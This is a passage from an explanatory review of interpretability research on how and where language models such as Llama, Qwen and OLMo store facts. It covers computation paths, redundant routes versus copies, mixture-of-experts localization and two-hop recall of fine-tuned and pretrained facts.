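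They therefore ran a third experiment. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and repeated Geva and colleagues' enrichment measure, now also counting top tokens that were only related in meaning to the Wikipedia words. Blocking early attention substantially lowered the share of such tokens in most Qwen models. But it also did so in Llama 3.2 3B, so the results do not divide simply by model family, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The measure also captures only how much subject-related information the model produces, not whether it still gets the particular fact right.

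Early attention could matter this much without storing any facts, because it assembles the subject's name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the original tracing work, gave this explanation for the strong effect it found in the earliest attention layers of GPT-J. Its blocking experiment suggested that attention at the subject was not important for recalling facts about it. On this reading, removing early attention in Qwen would keep the model from identifying the subject but leave the stored facts intact.

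Choe and colleagues tested a version of this objection with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, which left no pieces of a name to join. Early attention still had a large effect in the Qwen models, so name assembly is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They could not trace the difference between Qwen and the other models to MLP size, the number or type of attention heads, or vocabulary size.

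Yona and colleagues found the clearest entity neurons in the early MLPs of a Qwen2.5 model, which complicates this further. The two findings are compatible if early attention supplies information that these neurons need to respond. That would also explain why blocking the MLPs did so much damage in the second experiment. If so, the Qwen results are better evidence of how a model identifies a subject than of where it stores the facts.

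### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts behind particular facts in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight per token.

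Researchers asked a model each question in many languages and compared the experts it used when it answered correctly with those it used when it failed. To avoid experts that handle a language or a type of question, they excluded the first and last few layers and any expert that many questions relied on. For each question, they then switched off the remaining experts, about 20 out of 6,000. In over 40% of cases, the model no longer answered correctly.

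This is a large effect for about 0.3% of the experts, and it shows that a small part of a very large model can be decisive for a fact. Yet the 20 experts can come from many layers, and the model still answered without them in more than half of the cases. The method also works only for facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others, which are probably the facts it stores least robustly. Bandarkar and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of redundant and widely dispersed storage. This interpretation fits better with the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found in ordinary transformers than with one main location.

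## Several layers for one fact, and several routes to it

Hochman and colleagues searched for computation paths, which are sets of layers that are enough for a model to process a subject's name and answer a question about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a path turns the starting vectors of "Angela Merkel" into vectors from which the model can produce "German". A path is minimal if leaving out any one of its layers means the rest are no longer enough. Minimal paths can differ in length, and one fact can have several.

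They ran the search on 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Each model had to complete its prompts correctly with a one-token answer.

### Locking and isolating

To find where the path ends, the researchers first copy the name's vectors after a chosen layer into every higher layer, an operation they call lock. The rest of the prompt runs as usual, so the attention heads at "is" can still read from "Merkel" in later layers, but the vectors there no longer change. If the lock comes too early, the model produces a generic word such as "The". In the Merkel example, the earliest lock that still gives "German" comes after layer 9, so no later layer needs to change the name's vectors.

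To find out which of the layers up to 9 matter, they use another prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". Gates is also a person, and his name has the same number of tokens in the same position. An operation called isolate then sends Merkel's vectors through a chosen set of layers and gives Gates's vectors to the layers in between. For layers 4 and 8, it works like this:

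1. Layer 4 receives the starting vectors of "Angela Merkel", as if there were no layers before it.
2. Layer 8 receives layer 4's output.
3. The skipped layers receive the vectors from the Gates run.

Any information the skipped layers pass to "is" therefore supports the answer "English". If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name. This test is stricter than patching in a vector from a normal run, because layer 8 receives only what layer 4 computed from the starting vectors and the words before the name.

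The search is greedy and always takes the longest jump that works. In the example, a jump from the starting vectors into layer 5 is too long because it gives "English", but a jump into layer 4 gives "German". From there, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8. After each jump, the remaining layers run normally, and the model must give the right answer both with and without a lock at layer 9. The search stops when locking the output of the path's last layer gives "German".

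Each layer is on the path because the search rejected the jump that would have skipped it. That makes the layer necessary to this route, but the intact model may have other routes that avoid it. To look for one, the researchers repeated the search without the limit at layer 9, so that a path could end at any layer.

### The main paths

| | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
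|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean end layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean length, counting the starting vectors as one step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |

Nearly all the main paths contained more than one layer, which is evidence that no single layer turns a name into an attribute. The paths ended early, at about the depth where, according to earlier work, the model adds information about the subject to its vector.

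The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of main paths skipped at least one layer. In Llama, only 33.1% did, and the rest were unbroken runs through the first few layers. Llama's main paths ended at layer 4.61 on average. Since the layers are numbered from 0 and the starting vectors count as a step, a path that reached that layer without skipping any would have a length of 6.61. The actual mean length is 5.91, so the average path skips 0.7 layers. The same calculation gives 2.0 for Qwen.

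An unbroken run of early layers fits the localist view that recall takes place in one region, but it could also arise because everything later depends on the work of early layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the output of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. If layers 0 to 4 prepare a name for almost any use, a search for the layers needed to recall Merkel's mother tongue will identify all five, whether or not they contain anything about German.

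Hochman and colleagues also found that, in some cases, broad facts such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than specific ones such as a company's headquarters. However, the order of difficulty among fact types differed between the two models, and between the main and alternative paths of the same model. When the prompt put the subject before the relation, the main path ended somewhat later in Llama but not in Qwen, though few prompts had this order.

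### Whether the vector at the end of the path is enough

The team ran four more tests on the vector that a path produces. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer in each.

| Vectors at the subject's name | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path runs, then Gates in all later layers | under 1% | 5% | under 1% | 6% |
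| Gates up to the end of the path, then the finished vector | 56% | 23% | 44% | 23% |
| Finished vector in the path's layers and all later ones, Gates in the skipped layers | 66% | 52% | 47% | 35% |
| Finished vector in every layer | 63% | 38% | 37% | 21% |

When Gates replaced Merkel after the end of the path, the model almost never answered "German". The answer had therefore not yet reached the final position, which still had to get it from the name in later layers. This agrees with the three-stage account.

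The other three rows show that the finished vector is often not enough without the steps that led to it. Hochman and colleagues infer that earlier layers on the path also supply information the model needs. The size of this effect is uncertain, though, because the tests also disturb the model in other ways. Gates's vectors in the early layers can push the answer towards "English". Putting the finished vector in every layer removes Gates's vectors, but the early layers then receive a vector that has already passed through several layers, which never happens in a normal run. In Qwen, this did more harm than leaving Gates's vectors in the early layers.

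A more precise test separated two jobs that a layer on the path can do. It can transform the name's vectors for the next layer on the path, or it can supply information that attention carries from the name to later words. The team gave one layer on the path Gates's vectors as input but restored its normal output at the name. Attention in that layer then carried information about Gates to later words, while the path continued with Merkel. In Llama, 50.1% of main paths failed unless at least one layer passed information about the real subject to later words, as did 80.6% of alternative paths. The figures for Qwen were 63.8% and 82.4%. Paths that depended on this were longer, averaging 7.4 steps against 4.4 among Llama's main paths.

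About 15% of all paths needed information from the real name to reach later words as early as layer 0, before any layer could have added "German" to the name. The researchers had not expected this. A possible explanation is that part of the recall happens at the later words, starting from the name. If so, a path through the name's positions is only part of the model's route to the answer.

### Alternative and hybrid paths

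Without the limit on where a path could end, the search found a different path for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These paths were longer and deeper on average and skipped far more layers, about 6.5 each for Llama.

Hochman and colleagues regard these percentages as a lower bound on redundancy. Their greedy search follows only one sequence of jumps, so it can miss paths that begin with a shorter jump. They also tried only two limits, the end of the main path and the end of the model.

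The depth of the alternative paths is less informative than their existence, because a search that always takes the longest jump tends to find deep paths when it can. The researchers' own check is consistent with this. They repeated the search without Gates, instead giving each skipped layer the most recent vector from the path. The lengths hardly changed (8.99 against 9.47 for Llama's alternatives, 10.69 against 10.47 for Qwen's), but Llama's alternatives now ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, and Qwen's at 20.87 rather than 18.06. Llama's use of layers 27–30 rose from 1–3% of paths to 9–15%. The researchers suggest that conflicting information from Gates forces the model to work out the attribute earlier, and that the search postpones this step when there is no conflict.

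The deepest of these paths probably matter little in normal runs. Csordás and colleagues also tested skipping a layer at earlier tokens only and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. "Merkel" comes before "is", so an attribute that appears at "Merkel" only in layer 28 would have little chance to influence the answer. Their experiment used maths problems and removed one layer at a time, so it could have missed redundant contributions to factual recall.

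Hochman and colleagues also built hybrid paths, which join the first steps of a fact's main path to the last steps of its alternative. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of Llama's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's, and the average number of working hybrids per prompt was 2.75 for Llama and 4.13 for Qwen. So for about a third of the facts, layers from the alternative path could continue from a vector that the main path had produced. Sometimes one layer on one path did what several layers did on the other.

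### Why two routes are not two copies

Suppose that only the MLP in layer 8 links Merkel to German, and that either layer 2 or layer 5 can combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into the form that layer 8 responds to. Then (2, 8) and (5, 8) are both minimal paths, because each is enough to produce the answer and needs both of its layers to do so. But the model has only one copy of the fact, so deleting the link in layer 8 would break both paths.

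The study counts two paths as different if they are not identical, so different paths may share layers. The alternatives use deeper layers than the main paths on average across all prompts, but this does not show that the two paths for any one fact are separate. The hybrids suggest that the paths are connected, since there would be no reason for two independent copies to be compatible halfway through.

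Even two paths with no layer in common could depend on a single copy of the fact. The isolate operation controls only the vectors at the subject's name. Both paths start from the same token vectors and end at the same attention heads at the final position, and Geva and colleagues found signs that such heads store some links between subjects and attributes. If one of those heads stores the link from Merkel to German, each path only has to pass that head the information that the subject is Merkel.

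Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that a layer on a path may only prepare the name for extraction, or convert what earlier layers extracted into a usable form. Their experiments therefore don't fully support their conclusion that facts are spread over the weights of several layers.

They did look for one kind of preparation, the step at which the model identifies whose name it is processing. They took the vector at the last token of the name from each layer on a path and inserted it into an unrelated prompt to test whether the model would write out the full name. This worked for at least one layer on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Models can apparently recall an attribute without first forming a vector from which this method can recover the name. The method may miss names encoded in other formats, though, so the result does not show what the path's layers do instead.

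Research on other tasks and models shows how easily several routes can be mistaken for several copies. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They hid the subject, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored the subject's vectors in one group of layers at a time. Restoring layers 0–8 recovered 94.6% of the lost probability, and restoring layers 18–25 recovered all of it. Although this looks like two copies, the early group's effect depended on the late group. Recovery fell to 1.9% when they restored the early group but held the late group at its corrupted values. Restoring the late group worked whether or not they blocked the early one.

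They conclude that the early layers retrieve the fact and the late layers pass it on. Restoring only the MLP outputs is a more convincing test of this than blocking whole vectors, because blocking would also erase anything an independent early copy had written. Restoring those outputs recovered 91.7% in the early group but 20.7% in the late one. The late layers had seemed sufficient only because their restored vectors already contained the early layers' output. The isolate operation avoids this problem.

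In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete the "Mary and John" sentences with every other connection switched off. They penalized the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy while sharing only 96 connections. The team argues that having many such sets is part of a model's normal operation, whereas self-repair appears only after damage.

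The same experiment gives a reason not to call these sets copies. When the researchers removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though the second set lost only the 96 connections it shared with the first. Those connections may be essential in this setting, or the rest of the network may interfere with the second set once the first is gone. Either way, the model could not fall back on the second set, unlike in the (4, 4, 0) case of the toy example. The search had also favoured sets whose removal would damage performance, so it was not designed to find backups.

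Some differences between routes may come from the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models that were copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed when the researchers varied how common the tokens were, and also between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. However, in all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers attribute the differences to greedy pruning, which has to choose among connections the model can do without and chooses differently when the input changes slightly. A greedy search over layers could have the same problem, so it would be useful to know which layers all the working paths for a fact have in common.

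### Whether normal runs use the alternatives

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal runs. The intervention creates unusual conditions, such as sending a name's starting vectors straight into a middle layer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can mislead. They built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Normal class A inputs activate its first or second hidden unit, but never the third. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to class B inputs, the network answered A, as intended. For one of the two inputs, though, it did so entirely through the third unit, so the intervention had opened a pathway that no normal input uses. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens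 in Llama or Qwen.

Niwa and colleagues showed that two routes both operate in normal runs for facts that depend on a year. They controlled which words could read the year, then compared the right answer's lead over a competing one when only the subject could read it, when only the final position could, and when both could. In three of four models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the joint gain; in the fourth, it was 7% lower. Together, the routes accounted for 69–90% of the year's effect in the unmodified model. The researchers define a route as a path that information takes, and do not claim that each route has its own components. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for the alternative paths through the subject's name.

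### Separating copies from routes

Of the four claims about storage, the results count most clearly against the claim that a fact is stored mainly in one layer. A fact could still be stored mainly in several neighbouring layers, especially in Llama. The results support distributed processing, since most paths need several layers together, but they are only indirect evidence of distributed storage. They also support redundancy among routes, but do not establish that any fact is stored twice. The study did not test task-specific storage, because every prompt asked the model to complete a sentence.

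To test for copies of an existing fact, researchers would have to disable weights rather than reroute vectors. They could find the neurons and heads on Merkel's main path that the model needs for "German" but not for her other attributes or for other people's languages. They would then switch these off and run the path search again because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out, a backup cause may become visible only after the main one is gone. The search should find a working path with its own components specific to this fact if the model had a second copy, and nothing if both paths had depended on one copy.

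*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design to study how models represent whether something is alive. The researchers removed the circuit they had found, searched the rest of the network again, and recovered almost nothing in any of four models. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections; a similar search for backups of a fact could miss them for the same reason.

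*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner method for newly learned facts. It runs the model from before fine-tuning on new facts, but replaces selected weights with those from the fine-tuned model, at chosen layers and token positions. Unlike patching a vector, this changes only what the chosen components do. Weights that merely prepare names should already work in the original model, so they would not need replacing.

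To apply the test to computation paths, researchers would replace the weights of the main path's layers in one run and those of the alternative path's layers in another. If the two sets of layers do not overlap and replacing either one makes the old model give the new answer, the fact has two copies. If the old model gives the new answer only when layer 8 is among the replaced layers, the fact has one copy with several routes to it. The test cannot be used for Merkel's mother tongue, because there is no version of Llama that never learned this fact but is otherwise identical.

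## Early and late copies of newly learned facts

Two-hop questions, which combine two facts, suggest why a model might need the same fact in two places. To complete "The mother tongue of Joachim Sauer's wife is", a model has to get from Sauer to Merkel and then from Merkel to German. To complete "The word for bread in Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", it has to get from Merkel to German and then from German to "Brot". The link from Merkel to German is the second step in one question and the first step in the other.

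### The depth argument

A transformer runs its layers once per token, in a fixed order, so to combine two facts it has to look up the first in a lower layer than the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a model that stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10. By the time this model finds the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, the layer that could use it has already run. The model can avoid this problem by writing down the bridge entity before answering (chain of thought), because it processes each new token from the first layer. The experiments below mostly require the model to answer immediately.

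A single copy in a middle layer could be enough for both Merkel questions if the link from Sauer to Merkel is stored in a lower layer and the link from German to "Brot" in a higher one. But single copies can't work for every set of facts. Elizabeth II's eldest son is Charles, Charles's elder son is William, and William's paternal grandmother is Elizabeth II. Any two neighbouring facts in this circle make a two-hop question. With one copy of each, the first fact would have to be below the second, the second below the third, and the third below the first, which is impossible. A model that answers all three questions by looking up two facts in turn must therefore store at least one of the facts at two depths.

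Balesni and colleagues also estimate how often the order would be right by chance. If each fact had one copy in a random layer, half of all pairs would be in the right order. Extra copies would raise this share. With two randomly placed copies of each fact, it would be five in six, because the order fails only if both copies of the second fact lie below both copies of the first.

This shows only that spare copies would be useful. Models often fail two-hop questions even though they can recall each fact separately, and they may answer others without combining the two facts, for example because "Sauer's wife speaks German" appeared in the training text.

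### Feeding late vectors back into early layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched for the two lookups in six Llama and Pythia models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped any question that a model could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They used Patchscopes to see when each entity appeared. This method inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt and checks which entity the model then describes.

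When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) first became readable at "Imagine" in layer 8.9 on average. The final answer became readable at the last word in layer 13.5. When the model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them, the bridge entity became readable later, in layer 11.9. This suggests that the first lookup sometimes finishes too late, although only four of the six models showed this delay.

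The team then tried back-patching on the failed questions. They took the vector after a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the run continue from there. The model could then apply its early layers to a result it had first produced in a later layer. Depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers gave the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions.

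This would be expected if the second fact were available only in the lower layers, but the evidence is indirect. The team tried many pairs of layers and counted a rescue if any one pair worked, so some rescues may have been luck. Back-patching also gives the model more processing steps, which could help regardless of which layers store the fact. At "Imagine", it worked best with vectors from fairly low layers, which suggests that it often helped by giving the model a second chance at the first lookup rather than by making the second fact reachable.

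*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last word in layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.61). In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer (layer 5.37 against 9.47), but this comparison used only 42 questions. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, at several positions, and that later attention selects among them. A model that works like this can answer correctly without looking up each fact in order, so a correct answer is weak evidence about where the individual facts are stored.

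### Early and late layers after fine-tuning

Invented facts avoid this problem because no training text could have contained the combined answer. They also let researchers compare a model's weights before and after it learns a fact.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, built two small datasets, each of which assigns 20 invented people to 20 real cities. Each test question requires the model to combine a newly learned fact with one it already knows. In the First-hop dataset, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the question asks which language people speak in John Doe's city. In the Second-hop dataset, it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the question asks for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The new fact is the first step in the First-hop dataset and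 the second step in the other.

The researchers divide the components that answer such a question into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components prepare the input for them, and downstream components turn their output into the answer. In the language question, the informative components supply "Tokyo" and the downstream ones convert it to "Japanese".

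Each group has its own score. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, and let $R[a \leftarrow b]$ be its value after $b$ replaces $a$. A prime marks weights and vectors from the fine-tuned model. For a component $C$ with weights $W_C$, input $z_C$ and output $y_C = f_C(z_C, W_C)$, the informative and downstream scores are

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W_C'] - R$$

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z_C', W_C)] - R$$

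A high $I_C$ means that giving this one component its new weights makes the right answer more likely. A high $D_C$ means that the component, with its old weights, helps produce the right answer as long as its input already contains the new information.

The upstream score compares how much the component matters before and after the layers above it learn the fact. With $y_C^*$ for the component's average output and $R_{\text{late}}$ for the result when only the layers above $C$ have their new weights, it is

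$$U_C = \left(R_{\text{late}} - R_{\text{late}}[y_C \leftarrow y_C^*]\right) - \left(R - R[y_C \leftarrow y_C^*]\right)$$

Feng and colleagues approximated these scores for OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. For the language question, the informative components were mostly early and middle MLPs at John Doe's name. For the temple question, they were mostly late MLPs at the last word, with some late attention heads. The same kind of training had thus made useful changes to different weights, depending on the fact's role in the question.

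To test this directly, they fine-tuned every layer and then restored the original weights in either the first 24 layers or the last 8. In separate runs, they fine-tuned only one of these groups. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the 20 options, where 0 is perfect and 9.5 is chance.

| Layers with new weights | "Lives in" fact | Language question (new fact first) | "Mayor" fact | Temple question (new fact second) |
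|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Last 8, after training all | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| First 24, after training all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Last 8, only these trained | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| First 24, only these trained | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The two-hop columns support the depth argument. A new fact used in the first hop has to be in the first 24 layers, and one used in the second hop has to be in the last 8. When the new weights were in the wrong group of layers, the model mostly failed, though it still did somewhat better than chance.

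The direct questions are better evidence about copies. After training had changed every layer, the model still ranked the right mayor at or near the top when either group's new weights were removed. Each group was nearly enough without the other, which is close to the definition of redundant storage. For the "lives in" facts, the first 24 layers were enough, but the last 8 gave an average rank of 5.10, so they held a partial copy at best. Yet the last 8 layers learned the same facts perfectly when training could change only those layers, so a layer's ability to store a fact doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will put a full copy there.

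The temple question also hints at this. The model answered it better when only the last 8 layers had been free to learn (0.50) than when all layers had (1.80). Perhaps the lower layers learn the fact so quickly that training puts little pressure on the upper ones to learn it fully. The experiment also can't show how many copies there are within either group, since the "early" group covers three quarters of the model.

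The team reports this layer test only for OLMo-7B. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, they tested whether fine-tuned facts carry over to two-hop questions at all. On the First-hop dataset, the facts carried over in each model at some learning rates. Results on the Second-hop dataset were worse, although the rank of the right answer still improved clearly. Even OLMo, when trained at a learning rate about three times as high, learned the facts equally well but answered two-hop questions much worse. So the copies that fine-tuning creates may depend on the training settings as well as on the fact.

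### Learning to use a stored fact

A stored copy of a fact helps only if other weights can use it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns these weights when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. It can then reduce its error either by memorizing the consequence or by learning to derive it from the fact.

They tested this with an invented kind of consequence. They paired each of 20 cities with an animal and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model trained on 80 such facts and their consequences, then on 20 facts about new people without the consequences. It inferred the missing consequences much better if the earlier training had presented the facts before their consequences or mixed the two together. If the consequences had come first, it inferred little, although the training sentences were the same.

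The second test moved the acquired skill between models. The researchers took a model already trained on the facts, measured how its weights changed when it was then trained on their consequences, and added that change to a model that had learned other pairings of people and cities. The average rank of the right animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that added the weight change from training on the consequences alone, the average rank was 8.38. The change learned after the facts evidently included a way to get from a person's city to an animal, and this also worked for newly assigned cities. It also carried over some memorized answers, since the animals from the original pairings rose to an average rank of 3.30.

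A model can therefore fail a two-hop question for lack of these connecting weights, even if both facts are at suitable depths.

### Recall at the name or at the last word

Nief and colleagues examined where a model retrieves a new fact when answering a one-hop question. They fine-tuned four models on facts about which actors had co-starred in invented films. Then they used dynamic weight grafting to give the original model the fine-tuned weights at selected words only. They counted a run as successful if the correct co-star was among the five most likely next tokens.

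Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them only at all other positions restored almost none. The team calls retrieval at the name "enrichment", as in the three-stage account, and retrieval at the last word "recall".

Recall or enrichment alone was sometimes enough. Recall alone worked fairly well in Gemma and Llama 3, so these models could find the co-star even when the vectors at the actor's name came entirely from a model that had never learned the fact. It was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Enrichment seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL, which still did fairly well on the main test sentence when only the last word used the old weights, while the other three models scored close to zero.

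When either of two positions is sufficient for recall, the fact may still be stored only once, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. One middle layer could look up the co-star at either the name or the last word. To help isolate recall, Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models. Models that learn "A co-starred with B" usually can't complete the reverse, "B co-starred with A", which is known as the reversal curse. One model had therefore learned the sentence form but not the fact in the direction tested, while the other had learned the fact in both directions.

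At the last word, the team moved weights from the second model into the first. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving only the MLPs and the matrices that produce the attention output in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. This is good evidence that the late layers of these models hold new facts in a form they can retrieve at the last word, and it agrees with the results for the "mayor" facts in OLMo. These experiments tested recall, so they don't establish which layers enrichment uses. Gemma and Llama 3 have an early and a late copy if enrichment uses early layers, or one copy that works at two positions if it uses the same late layers.

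Fine-tuning Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films produced the same pattern. Each position alone recovered less of the performance than it had with the invented films, but the two together still recovered nearly all of it.

### When the right order is not enough

Balesni and colleagues tested whether a model can combine two new facts when they are put in the right order, as it should if depth were the only obstacle. They used facts about invented couples. Their models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of 693 such chains, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models what to do. The other 243 were for testing.

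Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually combine them by chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. The argument about random order implies that about half of the answers should have been right.

The researchers then controlled which layers of Llama 3 8B learned each kind of fact. They taught the marriages by changing only layers 0–12 and the birthplaces by changing only layers 12–24. Next they trained all layers on two-hop examples, and they went through the whole sequence twice. The model's error on unseen two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity didn't help either, since the model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

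The placement may not have been ideal. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, as OLMo-7B does, and in OLMo a fact that came second was useful mainly in the last 8 layers, above the range that Balesni and colleagues chose (layers 12–24). But Biran and colleagues could read the final answer in Llama 3 8B from about layer 13, so that range was a reasonable guess. Poor placement also can't explain why ordinary training failed, because ordinary training could store the facts in any layer.

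Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two internal representations of the same name. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the vector that results from reading "Hay". Training on the facts separately does nothing to make these two vectors alike.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found strong evidence for such a mismatch in a small transformer trained from scratch. The model had eight layers and learned 40,000 facts about abstract symbols. Its training also included two-hop questions, but these used only 95% of the facts, and the model saw the other 5% only individually.

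The model eventually learned to use these held-back facts in the first position of a new question, but never in the second. When it answered direct questions, the lower layers found the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into output. A linear formula predicted the model's final vector from its layer 5 vector almost perfectly in direct questions, but much less well in two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore did not have to store the held-back facts, so the model had no late copy to use in the second position.

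Zhang and colleagues fixed this in two ways. First, they trained the upper layers on the held-back facts again, using the model's internal vectors for the subject and relation as input instead of the symbols. The model then answered two-hop questions much better, although this training included none. In effect, the training gave the model a late copy of the facts in the right format.

The other solution was a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, so a single stored copy is available at two depths. This model answered 97% of the questions correctly when a held-back fact came second, and 84% when both facts were held back. With Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. Looping also made the formats more similar. The similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the vector for the same entity at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81,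 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

In OLMo, by contrast, training on "mayor" facts alone did create usable late copies. The difference may come from the models' earlier training. OLMo had already been trained on a vast amount of text, and its upper layers had probably learned to look up facts about cities such as Tokyo from internal vectors. The small model had to learn every such lookup from its two-hop examples.

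Models can also fail two-hop questions when the facts are in the prompt and don't have to be recalled from storage. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) prompted newly trained models with a few sentences giving people's birth years and saying who was born in the same year as whom. None of the models with up to 8 billion parameters could reliably beat guessing on a question that combined two of these sentences. The result depends on the model and the task, since Llama 3 8B did better than chance on Balesni and colleagues' version, which also put the facts in the prompt. Even so, a wrong two-hop answer is poor evidence that a late copy is missing.

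### From fine-tuned facts to pretrained ones

The clearest evidence for early and late copies comes from facts that models learned by fine-tuning. The evidence is less clear for facts such as Merkel's mother tongue, which models learn in pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text).

Newly learned facts resemble pretrained facts in some ways. Feng and colleagues found that the first lookup happens in early and middle layers at the subject and the second in later layers at the last word, much as Biran and colleagues found for pretrained facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that the reversal curse affects both kinds.

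Yet pretrained facts seem easier to combine. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact that mentioned something it already knew about, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. It knew the pretrained fact in about 65% of cases, so it answered almost a third of those questions correctly. When both facts were invented, it had done no better than chance.

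The difference could come from the bridge entity. Scala appears in pretraining text both as an answer and as a subject, often in the same passage, so the model may learn to treat the two internal vectors alike. But Hay appeared in only a few kinds of sentence. Balesni and colleagues also found that the model could combine two invented facts if each training document contained both, although it may then have learned a direct link from the first person to the city.

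Fine-tuning experiments may therefore underestimate how often a model has a usable late copy of a well-known fact. But the facts that Biran and colleagues tested came from pretraining, and the models often failed to use them as the second step in a chain of two facts. If the findings from the small transformer also apply to large models, the number of copies will differ from fact to fact. A model would be more likely to have a late copy of Merkel's mother tongue if its training text often referred to Merkel indirectly, with phrases such as "Sauer's wife", and then mentioned German.

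## Separate storage for different kinds of question

People can ask about a single fact in several ways. A model may have to complete "The capital city of France is", pick Paris from a list, or judge whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether language models use the same stored record each time, as a conventional database would, and concluded that they largely do not.

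They start from the hypothesis that one set of weights holds a fact and serves every question format. The model would still have to learn each format, for instance that a multiple-choice question calls for the number of an option. But once it can handle a format, it should be able to use any fact there that it can already retrieve in another format. If $E(f,t)$ is the training step at which fact $f$ first becomes retrievable in format $t$, the prediction is

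$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(t)\right)$$

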